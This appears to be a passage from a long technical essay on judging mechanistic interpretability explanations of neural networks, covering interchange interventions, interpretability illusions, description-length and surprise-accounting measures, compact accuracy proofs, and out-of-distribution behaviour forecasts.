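In indirect object identification (IOI), a model has to name the person who receives something. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. Sutter and colleagues trained maps on a million swaps for Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights. With random weights, accuracy was 100% at every model size, even though such models cannot do the task. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, yet the most complex map was nearly perfect at every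 stage of training. The accuracy of rotations followed the model's performance much more closely.

The theorem doesn't cover random networks, because they don't solve the task. But every run in these tests includes a swap, so the map could steer the network toward the right answer in any of them.

All of these test sentences were new, but their names had also appeared in training. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, no map they tried could align the algorithm with the random 410-million-weight model. On the fully trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the rotation did reasonably well. The map for the random model must have depended on the specific names it was trained on. The trained model apparently encodes who is giving the same way for all names, so a map learned on some names works on others. Testing on new names is the same precaution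 as holding out half the cities in a benchmark, and here it separated a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't. However, this result covers only one task and one model size, and even a map that works on new names may be doing some of the computation itself.

In the equality task, a map can score 80% on a random network even though the test inputs are fresh random numbers, so it can't have memorized them. The map probably computes much of the equality itself from the scrambled input that the random network passes along. This is as misleading as memorization, and holding out values doesn't detect it, but comparing the result with that of a random network does.

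The amount of data also matters. A third algorithm for the equality task stores a copy of x₁ and does the rest in one step. Its accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. With 1,280,000 training swaps, the non-linear map couldn't get above 55% even on those same swaps, but with only 1,000 it fitted over 99% of them. The map could evidently memorize a thousand swaps but not a million, so a large discovery set gives some protection against pure lookup.

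Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to limit how flexible a map may be, a problem that also arises with the size of probes. They suggest using rotations where there is reason to think the features are linear, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. Even rotations sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the rotations had learned part of the task themselves.

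### Does every network implement every algorithm?

Philosophers have argued about a similar result for decades. On a simple view, a physical object runs a program if we can pair the object's successive states with the program's. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 used *triviality arguments* against this view. Suppose a rock warming in the sun passes through three temperatures, and a program passes through the states "start", "add" and "stop". If we pair them in order, the rock counts as running the program. Since anyone can write such a pairing after seeing the object's states, nearly any object would run nearly any program on this view.

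David Chalmers responded that the program's state must have several parts, each corresponding to a part of the object, and that the causal relations among the program's parts must match those among the object's parts. They must match even for states that never came up, so the object must be one that would have done the right thing if the program's state had been different. The rock's pairing fails because it covers only what actually happened.

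Interchange interventions test such what-if cases. Geiger and colleagues see the theorem of Sutter and colleagues as a stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones, because it satisfies the causal requirement that was supposed to block them.

They accept that if we allow any map, the network implements all of these algorithms, because the map lets us control the network fully and answer every what-if question we can ask using the algorithm. But they argue that showing that a network implements an algorithm may explain very little. We normally want an explanation to help us predict what a network will do on inputs we haven't tried, or after more training, and a map that has little to do with how the network works is unlikely to help.

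Their example is a circuit in which one unit computes L and another computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. No unit computes R, but R is true exactly when L and the answer agree, so an invertible translation turns this circuit into one that has both L and R. The translation is awkward to use because making L false while leaving R alone requires us to fix the first unit and also rewire the second so that it ignores x₁ and x₂. If someone told us that this circuit compares each pair separately, we would expect it to cope with a new kind of object as soon as it could tell two of them apart, but we have no reason to expect that from how the circuit actually works.

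Separating control from explanation, as this reply does, seems right, but it means that an explanation must predict what happens on new inputs as well as pass the intervention test. Geiger and colleagues add that the maps in the theorem were very hard to learn. This was true of the maps for the algorithm that copies x₁, but the maps for L and R could be learned even on random networks.

Another option is to make the criterion stricter. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) defines a version in which each step of the algorithm must correspond to particular steps of the network, so matching the effects of interventions isn't enough. The paper leaves open how often typical explanations meet this standard.

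### Swaps that open an unused path

Rotations can also mislead in a way that held-out inputs don't reveal. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. A three-unit network can show it. On input x, units A and C both equal x, and unit B is always 0. The output is 2B + C, which equals x, so A has no effect on it.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. We swap along the direction that mixes A and B equally, so their sum changes from 1 to 5. The increase of 4 is split evenly, giving A = 3 and B = 2. The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if this direction carried the input. The same happens for every pair of inputs, so the interchange-intervention accuracy is 100% on any held-out set. Yet the network normally sends x through C alone. Swapping only A has no effect, nor does swapping only B, which is 0 for both inputs. The combined swap works only because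 it gives B a value that B never normally has, which activates a path that the network doesn't normally use.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that the illusions Makelov and colleagues found may come from the way Makelov and colleagues evaluated them. According to Sutter and colleagues' summary of the exchange, Wu and colleagues also argued that whether these results count as illusions depends on how one defines causality. In the toy network, the mixed direction is a cause in the sense that it controls the output, but the network doesn't normally compute its output that way. Explanations of mechanisms usually claim to describe the normal computation, so the objection still matters for them.

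Interventions generally push networks into unnatural states. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric argument for this in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose the natural states of two units lie within a circle of radius 1. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge. If we take the first coordinate from one and the second from the other, we get (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. With enough swaps, this happens for nearly every shape except a box aligned with the units. The researchers also measured the effect in three popular methods, including a version of distributed alignment search. In each case, the altered states differed from natural ones by more than natural states differ from each other.

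The difference is harmless if later layers ignore it, at least for claims about the network's overall behaviour. In other cases it produces the right answer for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues built a network in which a positive score means class A. They turned class B inputs into class A by adding the average difference between the two classes to the activations. The table shows the next layer's three units, whose sum is the score.

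| Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first case, altered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second case, altered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both alterations flip the answer, as the hypothesis predicts, but the first does so through unit 3, which is never active for natural inputs. An analyst who looked only at the score would count this as a success. In an extended version of the network, the same alteration also changes the answer to a third class, but only in some contexts, so testing in one context could miss it.

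To reduce the problem, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to alignment search that pulls each altered state toward the average of natural states with the variable values the swap was meant to produce. On a 7-billion-weight language model, a small penalty brought the altered states closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. In a synthetic task, maps trained with the penalty also worked better on classes they hadn't been trained on. The researchers warn that altered states closer to natural ones may still activate otherwise unused paths. The penalty also wouldn't necessarily rule out the tables of Sutter and colleagues. Those tables send every new combination to a state that the network never reaches on its own, but the proof doesn't require that state to be far from a natural one.

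### Inputs on which the match holds

An accuracy of 78% could mean an algorithm is roughly right everywhere, or exactly right on some inputs and wrong on others. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) give a way to distinguish these cases. They keep the inputs that the network answers correctly and link two of them if swaps between them succeed in both directions. They then search for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked, and train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

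Li and colleagues first tried this on GPT-2 small after training it to evaluate "(P and Q) or S", where P, Q and S are simple conditions. They deliberately matched the final answer with a location too early in the model, and 78% of swaps still gave the predicted answer. The inputs fell into two groups. In one, "P and Q" was false, so the answer depended only on S. In the other, "P and Q" was true. This suggests that the location stores S and not the answer. If the three conditions are independent and each is true half the time, swapping S alone should give the predicted answer in 13 cases out of 16, or 81%, which is close to the observed 78%. By repeating the procedure, they recovered the remaining steps and concluded that the model computes "(P and Q) or S" as written, and not the equivalent "(P or S) and (Q or S)".

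In one experiment, a pretrained model, Gemma 2 2B, had to find a fact in a list of ten, such as who filled which cup. The hypothesis was that the model keeps track of the relevant item's position. Swaps succeeded in both directions for only 24% of pairs. The hypothesis held mainly for the first three items and the last one, and failed for the six in between. A classifier given only the position picked out new inputs on which 90% of swaps succeeded, and one that used features from a sparse autoencoder reached 98%.

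The classifier is essential to this method because Li and colleagues choose each group for the success of the swaps within it. High accuracy inside the group is therefore guaranteed, and it is evidence only if the boundary also holds for new inputs.

Even then, a high score can fail to support an explanation. Li and colleagues examined a direction in Llama 3.1 8B that was supposed to represent the language spoken in a city. Only 14.3% of held-out swaps succeeded overall, but about 98% succeeded within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another shouldn't change the answer, so a swap with no effect would also have succeeded. They conclude that the direction doesn't represent language in general. A high score within a group supports an explanation only if the group includes swaps that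 are supposed to change the answer.

### How certain is the score?

Interchange-intervention accuracy is an average over a sample, and researchers often report it without a margin of error. They may also check it during the test and stop when it looks good. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses both habits. The first step is to state which inputs and interventions the score is meant to cover. For instance, a test might swap each of an explanation's variables with probability 0.1 or 0.5. The second test is much more severe, so the two scores measure different things.

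If researchers fix the number of swaps n in advance, the true accuracy lies within

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of the measured one, with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose 950 of 1,000 swaps succeed. With δ = 0.05 the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so the true accuracy is between about 91% and 99%. A difference of two points between methods would mean little at this sample size. A margin of one point would take over 18,000 swaps.

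This formula doesn't account for repeated checking, where each look at the data adds another chance of error. Asiaee divides the permitted error among all possible stopping points, replacing δ with 6δ/(π²n²), which adds up to δ over all values of n. The margin after 1,000 swaps grows to 9.5 points, but researchers may stop at any point. A more elaborate method, which takes advantage of scores that vary little, needed 10 to 30 times fewer swaps in the paper's experiments.

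Researchers can also search for failures without distorting the result. Suppose a risky type of swap makes up 1% of the intended tests, but they choose it 20% of the time to find errors sooner. They can correct for this by weighting each of those results by 1/20. When Asiaee applied these methods to image classifiers and to IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, some explanations kept their high scores, but some apparent differences between methods lacked statistical support.

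The guarantee covers only the stated inputs and interventions. On sentences with familiar names, the alignment with a random Pythia model would get a high certified score because it succeeds on nearly all such swaps. Researchers would have to include new names in the population they make claims about to detect the memorization.

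## Is a shorter explanation more likely to capture the mechanism?

Measuring the length of an explanation requires no further runs of the network, unlike the tests described so far, which run it on new inputs, with random weights or with swapped activations. A table needs another entry for every input it covers, while a rule stays the same length. An explanation that grows in proportion to the number of inputs is therefore probably storing answers.

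### Counting bits

Recording a choice among N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits, which is about 3.3 bits for a digit. A table for the network that returns the last digit of a sum has 100 answers, so it takes about 332 bits if the answers are listed in an agreed order. The rule, written as (a+b)%10, has eight characters, or 64 bits at eight bits per character. For a network that adds two numbers from 0 to 99 and returns the last two digits, the table has 10,000 answers and takes over 66,000 bits, while the rule needs one more character, for a total of 72 bits.

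The network with five stored mistakes needs a longer explanation. Each exception takes 6.6 bits to identify the input and 3.2 bits to specify which of the nine wrong answers the network gives. The rule and its five exceptions together take about 113 bits, far fewer than the table needs. The table would be shorter only if there were 28 or more exceptions.

This way of comparing explanations is called *minimum description length*. It prefers the explanation with the smallest total

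L(explanation) + L(data | explanation)

where L is a length in bits. The second term is the cost of whatever the explanation leaves open. If an explanation gives the observed answer a probability of p, that answer costs −log₂ p bits. A vague explanation is short but leaves a lot to add, while a table leaves nothing to add but is long itself.

Counting bits makes it possible to compare explanations without held-out inputs, provided the discovery set is large enough. For the 60 observed answers, the table takes 199 bits, and the rule with its three visible exceptions takes about 91. With fewer than 20 observed answers, though, the table would be shorter than even a perfect rule.

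### Description length for probes

Probes show why length can be more informative than accuracy. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a probe with 1,000 hidden units learned real parts of speech and randomly assigned tags with almost equal accuracy. In 2020, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed instead measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the tags using a probe.

Imagine a sender who knows each word's tag and a receiver who has only the network's activations for the words. In the *online code*, they proceed as follows:

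1. The sender transmits the tags of a small first batch without any help. With 45 possible tags, this costs about 5.5 bits per word.
2. Both train the same probe on that batch.
3. The sender transmits the next batch using the probe's predictions, so a tag to which the probe gives a probability of p costs −log₂ p bits.
4. Both retrain the probe on everything sent so far, and they continue until all the tags have arrived.

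Suppose encoding the tags of 1,000 words takes about 5,490 bits without a probe. The first 100 take 549 bits. If the next 400 take 2 bits each and the last 500 take half a bit each, the total is about 1,600 bits. With random tags, the probe can't predict a word's tag until it has seen that word, so the later batches might take 5 and 4 bits per word, or about 4,550 bits in total. Given enough examples, both probes could reach almost the same accuracy, but the one trained on random tags would need nearly three times as many bits.

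Voita and Titov also tried a *variational code*, in which the sender transmits the probe's weights only as precisely as necessary and then transmits the corrections. The two codes led to the same conclusions, and both gave more stable results than accuracy did.

The online code still uses held-out data, because it tests each probe on a new batch after training it only on earlier ones. It adds up the held-out scores over the whole course of learning instead of reporting only the last one. Like other probing results, a short code doesn't show that the network uses the property.

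### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organization that looks for mathematical explanations of neural networks, proposed a related measure in 2024. As ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* defines it,

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

Both terms are in bits. The first counts how many things in the explanation had to turn out a certain way for no apparent reason, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given the explanation.

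The post's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs feed into two halves of the circuit, and a final OR gate combines the results. The gates look random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations. Each row of the table adds one observation to those above it.

| Observation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
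| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, TRUE and FALSE are equally likely for each input, so 256 TRUEs amount to 256 bits of surprise. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time. Specifying that the last gate is an OR and not an AND takes 1 bit and reduces the remaining surprise to 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits.

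Next, we compare the 15 pairs of corresponding connections in the two halves. In each of the 8 pairs nearest the inputs, exactly one connection has a NOT gate. In each of the other 7, both have one or neither does. Specifying this takes 15 bits. If we still treat the AND and OR gates as random, the two halves are now slightly negatively correlated (−0.125). The chance of TRUE rises to 0.78125, which hardly changes the total.

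The last observation takes 7 bits to specify, one for each pair of AND and OR gates, and it completes the explanation. NOT (A AND B) is the same as (NOT A) OR (NOT B), so the pattern makes one half of the circuit the negation of the other. For any input, one half is true, so the OR of the two is always true. The researcher who designed the circuit had built one half at random and made the other its negation, so there was no further structure to find. Someone who gave up on the NOT gates because they saved less than a tenth of a bit would have missed this explanation.

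Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, distinguishes surprise accounting from minimum description length by its purpose. Minimum description length is a method for choosing a model for some data. If the data are the 256 inputs and their outputs, the method will select a circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. That circuit predicts every output but doesn't explain why the original circuit, with all its gates, never outputs FALSE. Surprise accounting takes the original circuit as given and scores explanations of its behaviour.

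ARC accepts a lookup table as good enough when a network has memorized facts and no other explanation has a lower total surprise. This fits the earlier cases in which a stored table was the mechanism.

ARC's *AlgZoo* applies the method to tiny trained networks. The smallest has 10 weights. It takes two numbers and outputs the position of the second largest, meaning the smaller one, and is wrong about once in 13,000 inputs. Researchers explained its accuracy by dividing the possible inputs into regions in which the network computes a weighted difference of the two numbers. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights took 14 bits, and comparing the two coefficients in four of the regions took 4. In the other two regions, the coefficients are equal to within one part in 2¹¹, which took another 22 bits, for a total of about 40.

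ARC uses "full understanding" to mean that the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimization that went into selecting the network. The 40 bits plausibly meet this standard, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. The researchers also think they more or less understand a network with 32 weights, but not one with 432. The larger network finds the second largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They know what several of its 16 neurons compute, such as the largest number so far, and they built a similar network by hand with 99% accuracy. But they can't match most of the trained neurons to the handmade ones or derive the 95.3% from what they know. By the looser standards of much circuit research, this partial understanding might already count as an explanation.

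### Proofs of accuracy

A proof offers another way to measure an explanation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks were right on 99.92% of inputs on average. The researchers then used the weights to prove a lower bound on each network's accuracy. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it.

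The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. This gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding, and it quickly becomes impossible for larger networks.

The shorter proofs use more of the mechanism. The networks have a single attention head, which attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its share of attention by about 3.4 relative to the others. Given 5, 10, 20 and 21, the head puts about 77% of its attention on 21 and nearly all the rest on 20, so the network outputs 21. The *cubic* proof uses only part of this mechanism. It splits the network into separate paths and shows that if the network is right on certain simple inputs, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on more varied ones. The *sub-cubic* proofs also use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's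 size, which lets them cover many cases at once.

| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. Shorter proofs than that give much weaker guarantees. Without the refinement in the third row, the proof handles terms that share a variable by assuming the worst value of that variable for each term separately, even if those values can't occur together.

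A short explanation is not necessarily a good one, since proving that accuracy is at least 0% takes no work. We have to compare how much explanations of the same length guarantee. Gross and colleagues found that sub-cubic proofs gave better guarantees for networks whose attention depended on little besides size. So the guarantee depends on how faithful an explanation is to the network's internal steps, as well as on its length.

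But a proof must cover the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each shifting a score up or down by 1. If the directions are random, the total shift is typically about 10, but a proof has to allow for 100. When the researchers simplified several matrices separately and combined the worst cases, the resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

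ARC concludes that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. It proposes using a *heuristic explanation* instead, which assumes that there is no further structure until someone points it out. We reason this way when we expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, although nobody has proved it. A heuristic explanation of the same kind of network gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. However, the estimate can be wrong if the network has structure that nobody has noticed.

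### Rival accounts of group multiplication

Researchers have also used proofs to judge between explanations. A *group* is a set of operations that we can combine and undo, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects. They train a network to take two reorderings and output the single one that has the same effect as doing both. There are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs.

In 2023, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues argued that such networks use *representations*. A representation assigns a matrix to each reordering, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined reordering. In 2024, Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied the same task and kind of network but argued for a different algorithm, based on *cosets*. Cosets are equal-sized blocks of reorderings, such as all those that move the same object to first place.

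In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both accounts had missed. The weights store a small set of vectors, and each matrix only shuffles them. With five objects there can be five vectors, evenly spaced in four dimensions. If the vectors have length 1, each has a dot product of 1 with itself and −1/4 with any other.

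For inputs x and y, the network scores each possible answer z roughly as

score(z) = −Σ w(b, b′) × (b · g b′), with w(b, b′) = ReLU(a · b − a · b′)

The sum runs over all pairs of vectors b and b′, and a is a fixed vector. The reordering g undoes x and y around z, and it leaves everything in place exactly when z is the right answer. For the right answer, pairs of identical vectors have a weight w of zero, and every other pair contributes w/4. For a wrong answer, g moves some vectors onto others, and a pair in which g moves b′ onto b contributes −w instead of w/4, so the right answer gets the highest score.

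To test this account, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that builds an idealized network from the explanation and calculates how far the right answer leads the others. The program then checks whether the real network differs enough from the ideal one to overturn that lead. The lead in the ideal network is the same for all 14,400 inputs, which saves computation. A false explanation can't inflate the result, because the program counts the network's answer as correct only if it can prove that it is.

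For reorderings of five objects, the proof ran three times faster than brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained networks. The researchers couldn't obtain any useful guarantee from either earlier account alone. This favours the new account, but not decisively, because they wrote the proofs for the earlier accounts themselves and someone else might find better ones. For the other 55% of networks, a weaker guarantee could mean that the explanation is wrong or only that the proof is loose.

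Later work supports the role of representations. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies two-layer networks trained on every possible pair, with neurons that square their inputs. It proves that, from almost any random start, an idealized form of training makes each neuron settle on a single *irreducible* representation, one that doesn't split into smaller ones.

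This kind of general result shortens explanations of individual networks but can't replace them. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that the representations a network uses vary with the random seed, and that researchers discover them only after training. Reorderings of five objects have seven irreducible representations, so stating which ones a network uses takes up to 7 more bits, and describing the vectors takes additional bits.

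### Which kind of short?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, start from this dispute and ask what should make us prefer one explanation to another. Drawing on the philosophy of science, they list virtues that make an explanation more likely to be true. Of these, they consider simplicity, success on new data, and being hard to vary the most important for choosing between explanations. They judge compact proofs a promising method because these reward both accuracy and simplicity, though Jaburi also worked on the proofs for group multiplication.

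An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit to it would increase

log(accuracy) − complexity

where accuracy is the probability the explanation gives to the data. With both terms in bits, this is the total description length with the sign reversed. The digit rule does well by this standard, since changing its 10 to a 9 would spoil 55 of the 100 answers. The table does worse. Deleting one of its rows saves 3.3 bits and leaves one answer open, which costs 3.3 bits, so the total stays the same.

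Simplicity is hard to define because different measures can rank explanations differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of things an explanation refers to, the number of bits needed to state it, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. Suppose one sparse autoencoder has 1,000 features, 20 of them active on a typical input, and another has a million features, 15 of them active. The larger one is simpler by the number of active features. But identifying a feature takes about 10 bits in the smaller autoencoder and 20 in the larger. If recording each active feature's strength takes another 8 bits, describing a typical input takes about 360 bits with the smaller autoencoder and 420 with the larger, even before counting the bits needed to describe the million features.

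According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, training autoencoders for description length instead of sparsity avoids undesirable feature splitting and gives a principled way to choose the number of features. Penalizing only the number of active features can favor the wrong kind of simplicity, as it did for the cross-layer transcoder that learned a lookup table.

The number of bits also depends on the language. Suppose the analyst sees the digit network return 5 for both 3+8 and 3+9. A language that lists exceptions one at a time needs about 20 bits for these two. Another language might also allow clauses of the form "first digit x, second digit y or more, answer z", which take about 10 bits plus a bit or so to mark the type of clause. A single clause for 3 followed by 8 or more then covers both exceptions in about half the bits. But a clause for 3 followed by 7 or more is exactly as long and fits the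 discovery set equally well, although it is wrong about 3+7. The second language therefore allows an overfitted explanation that is shorter than the true list.

The standard mathematical reply is that any program in one general-purpose language will run in another if we add a translator, so the shortest descriptions in the two languages differ by at most the translator's length, however much data there is. This makes the choice of language unimportant when data is unlimited, but a translator may be far longer than a 64-bit rule. Also, no algorithm can find the shortest program in every case.

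Surprise accounting has the same problem. Charging 1 bit for the final OR gate assumes that an AND gate was equally likely. Hilton acknowledges that the example relies on one assumption about how circuits arise, that explanations may need other assumptions, and that much of the accounting is still informal.

### Short descriptions that leave out the steps

The shortest description of a network's outputs may contain none of the network's steps, as with the circuit that always outputs TRUE. It can also imply the wrong steps. For example, a network that has stored all 100 digit sums looks up each answer in a table. The table takes 332 bits to describe and a rule that gives the same outputs takes 64, so choosing the shortest description would select the rule even though the network uses the table.

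One remedy is to count the network's internal states as part of the data. The rule doesn't predict which units become active, so we would have to add a separate description of the activations to its length. An explanation that includes the 100 stored entries would predict both the activations and the answers, so it could be shorter in total. But we would then have to describe every activation, including those that don't affect the output, and somebody would have to decide how precisely to record them. Which explanation is shorter therefore depends heavily on what the explanations have to describe.

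Even a perfect description of every weight can fail to explain how a network works. AlphaZero learned to play board games by playing against itself, without examples from human games. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* points out that a short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed would in principle reproduce the network exactly. It is far shorter than a list of the weights and matches the network on every input, in and out of distribution. But running the program means training the network again, which produces the same unexplained weights.

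To deal with this, the researcher suggests also limiting the time a description takes to run. An explanation might then be a series of programs, from a short and very slow one to longer and faster ones. The researcher also suggests separating structure from noise. A random string of a million digits has no description much shorter than itself, yet "it's random" covers everything worth knowing about it. *Sophistication* therefore measures only the length of the part that describes the structure. The researcher calls these ideas half-baked and says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case of this kind.

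### Networks with no short explanation

Critics of interpretability doubt that large networks have short explanations. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind might be a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model itself could probably have been much smaller. Summaries also tend to omit rare cases, where many of the risks lie.

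The argument is strong against one-paragraph explanations of whole models. No rule derives the capital of Mongolia from the capital of Peru, so a model that stores a million such facts needs a million entries, and so does any complete explanation of it. The argument is weaker against explanations of single behaviours, because a model can store a vast number of facts and still add numbers by a method that fits on a page. We also can't tell from a model's size how much of it is redundant.

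ARC accepts the point about human readers. Its 2025 paper *Competing with sampling* allows an explanation to be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, because a computer program would use it to estimate quantities such as how often the network causes a catastrophe. ARC would judge the explanation by whether the program's estimates are at least as accurate as those from running the network on random inputs for the same amount of computing time, rather than by its length.

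A good explanation could let us estimate the probability of a rare event with far fewer runs than random sampling needs. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Observing one catastrophe by random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each chance separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

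Allowing explanations this large brings back the risk of memorization. An explanation that only has to yield the network's average output could just contain that number. ARC therefore requires good estimates for questions picked at random from a family. The explanation can be at most roughly as large as the network, so it can't store a separate answer to each question if there are enough possible questions. So explanations still need a length limit, even if nobody will read them.

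The estimates must also be *mechanistic*, meaning the program may not assume that unseen inputs behave like the ones it has tried. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred inputs and nothing in the explanation accounts for this, the program must treat it as a fact about those hundred inputs only. A held-out test, by contrast, relies on the tested inputs being typical of the rest. A mechanistic estimate could in principle detect a network that behaves well on every test input and badly elsewhere. But ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

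So far, the approach works for untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates the average output of wide networks with random weights without running them, and does so more accurately than sampling. Trained networks are harder because training adds structure that the program has to account for. One proposal is to describe a more structured random process that could have produced the trained weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* likens this to efficiently compressing the weights, so compression would again be a way of finding explanations.

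In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano (2026) divides the programme into two bets. The first is that every behaviour of a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour (by training, for instance), which he gives a probability below one half. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. In the discussion of the post, he says that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks by its own standard, and that explaining those in *AlgZoo* would be a huge milestone.

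## Can an explanation predict behaviour on a kind of input it was not built from?

ARC wants estimates that don't assume unseen inputs behave like the ones already tried. Researchers can test ordinary explanations in a similar spirit by using them to predict what a network will do on a new kind of input.

Predicting behaviour on a new kind of input is harder than predicting it on new samples of a familiar kind, because explanations based on different mechanisms can give the same predictions for every familiar input, as the labels "French" and "parliament" did. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model whose training data include only male doctors and no other men. A neuron that makes the model choose the Spanish masculine article "el" could stand for "doctor" or for "male". The model infers gender from profession only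 if the neuron stands for "doctor". Even an explanation that is right about familiar inputs can fail on new ones, as the projected copies did on unseen patterns of brackets.

A forecast is a fair test only if researchers fix it before they see the results. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) did this, although its forecasts were about tasks, not new kinds of input. It studied function vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that make the model carry out a task. Before running any of six models, it set a range of expected scores for each of a dozen word tasks. It predicted 0.30 to 0.50 for forming plurals, and the result was 0.96. It predicted that capitalizing a word would fail, with a score of at most 0.05, and the result was 0.47. Without the written ranges, it would have been easy to explain both results afterwards.

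A forecast should also be compared with a baseline that ignores the network's internals. If 90% of networks trained in a certain way do the same thing on new inputs, someone who knows only that can predict a network's behaviour correctly 90% of the time. A model's confidence in its answer is another useful baseline, because anyone can read it from the output.

### A counting rule and a nesting rule

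*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* trained its 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses as true or false. Half of the training strings were properly nested, like `(()())`, and labelled "true". The others had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, like `))`, and were labelled "false". A network can classify all of these correctly by counting, answering "true" whenever the two numbers are equal. It can also use a nesting rule, which additionally requires each closing parenthesis to match an earlier opening one. The rules disagree only on strings like `)(`, which were absent from the training data. The researchers used 1,000 of these strings as the new kind of input.

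The networks had one to three layers and varied in number of attention heads, weight decay and random seed. All reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but their outputs varied widely on the new ones. Sixty-six networks classified every new string as true, as the counting rule requires. Twenty-eight classified at least 90% of them as false, as the nesting rule requires, but only three of those classified all of them as false.

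Another 18 networks, all with one layer and no weight decay, followed neither rule. They classified a new string as true if it began with an opening parenthesis. This shortcut would be right on only 75% of familiar strings, so the networks can't have relied on it there, and their answers on those strings didn't reveal it. The researchers suspect it is left over from early training, since many other one-layer networks seemed to pass through the same phase.

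To predict which rule a network would follow, the researchers examined how its heads distribute attention from the final position, where the network gives its answer. They call a position a *violation* if more parentheses have closed than opened by that point. In `())(`, only the third position is a violation. A head counts as *hierarchical* if its attention separates violations from all other positions on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both. Because the nesting rule depends on detecting violations, they predicted that a network with at least one hierarchical head would apply that rule to the new strings.

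Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head classified most of the new strings as false (the forecast's precision), and 68% of those that classified most of them as false had a hierarchical head (its recall). None of the one-layer networks had a hierarchical head or learned the nesting rule.

These hit rates come from the same population of networks the researchers had been studying, and two-layer networks tend toward nesting anyway. The researchers therefore also made forecasts for held-out networks and compared three predictors. The first uses only a network's depth, width and weight decay. The second is the hierarchical-head rule. The third uses 15 summary numbers about attention, such as the largest attention weight, that are not based on the idea of nesting. The table gives each predictor's AUROC for telling nesting networks from the others,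 where 0.5 is chance.

| Predictor | Held-out networks chosen at random | Held-out combination of depth and weight decay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

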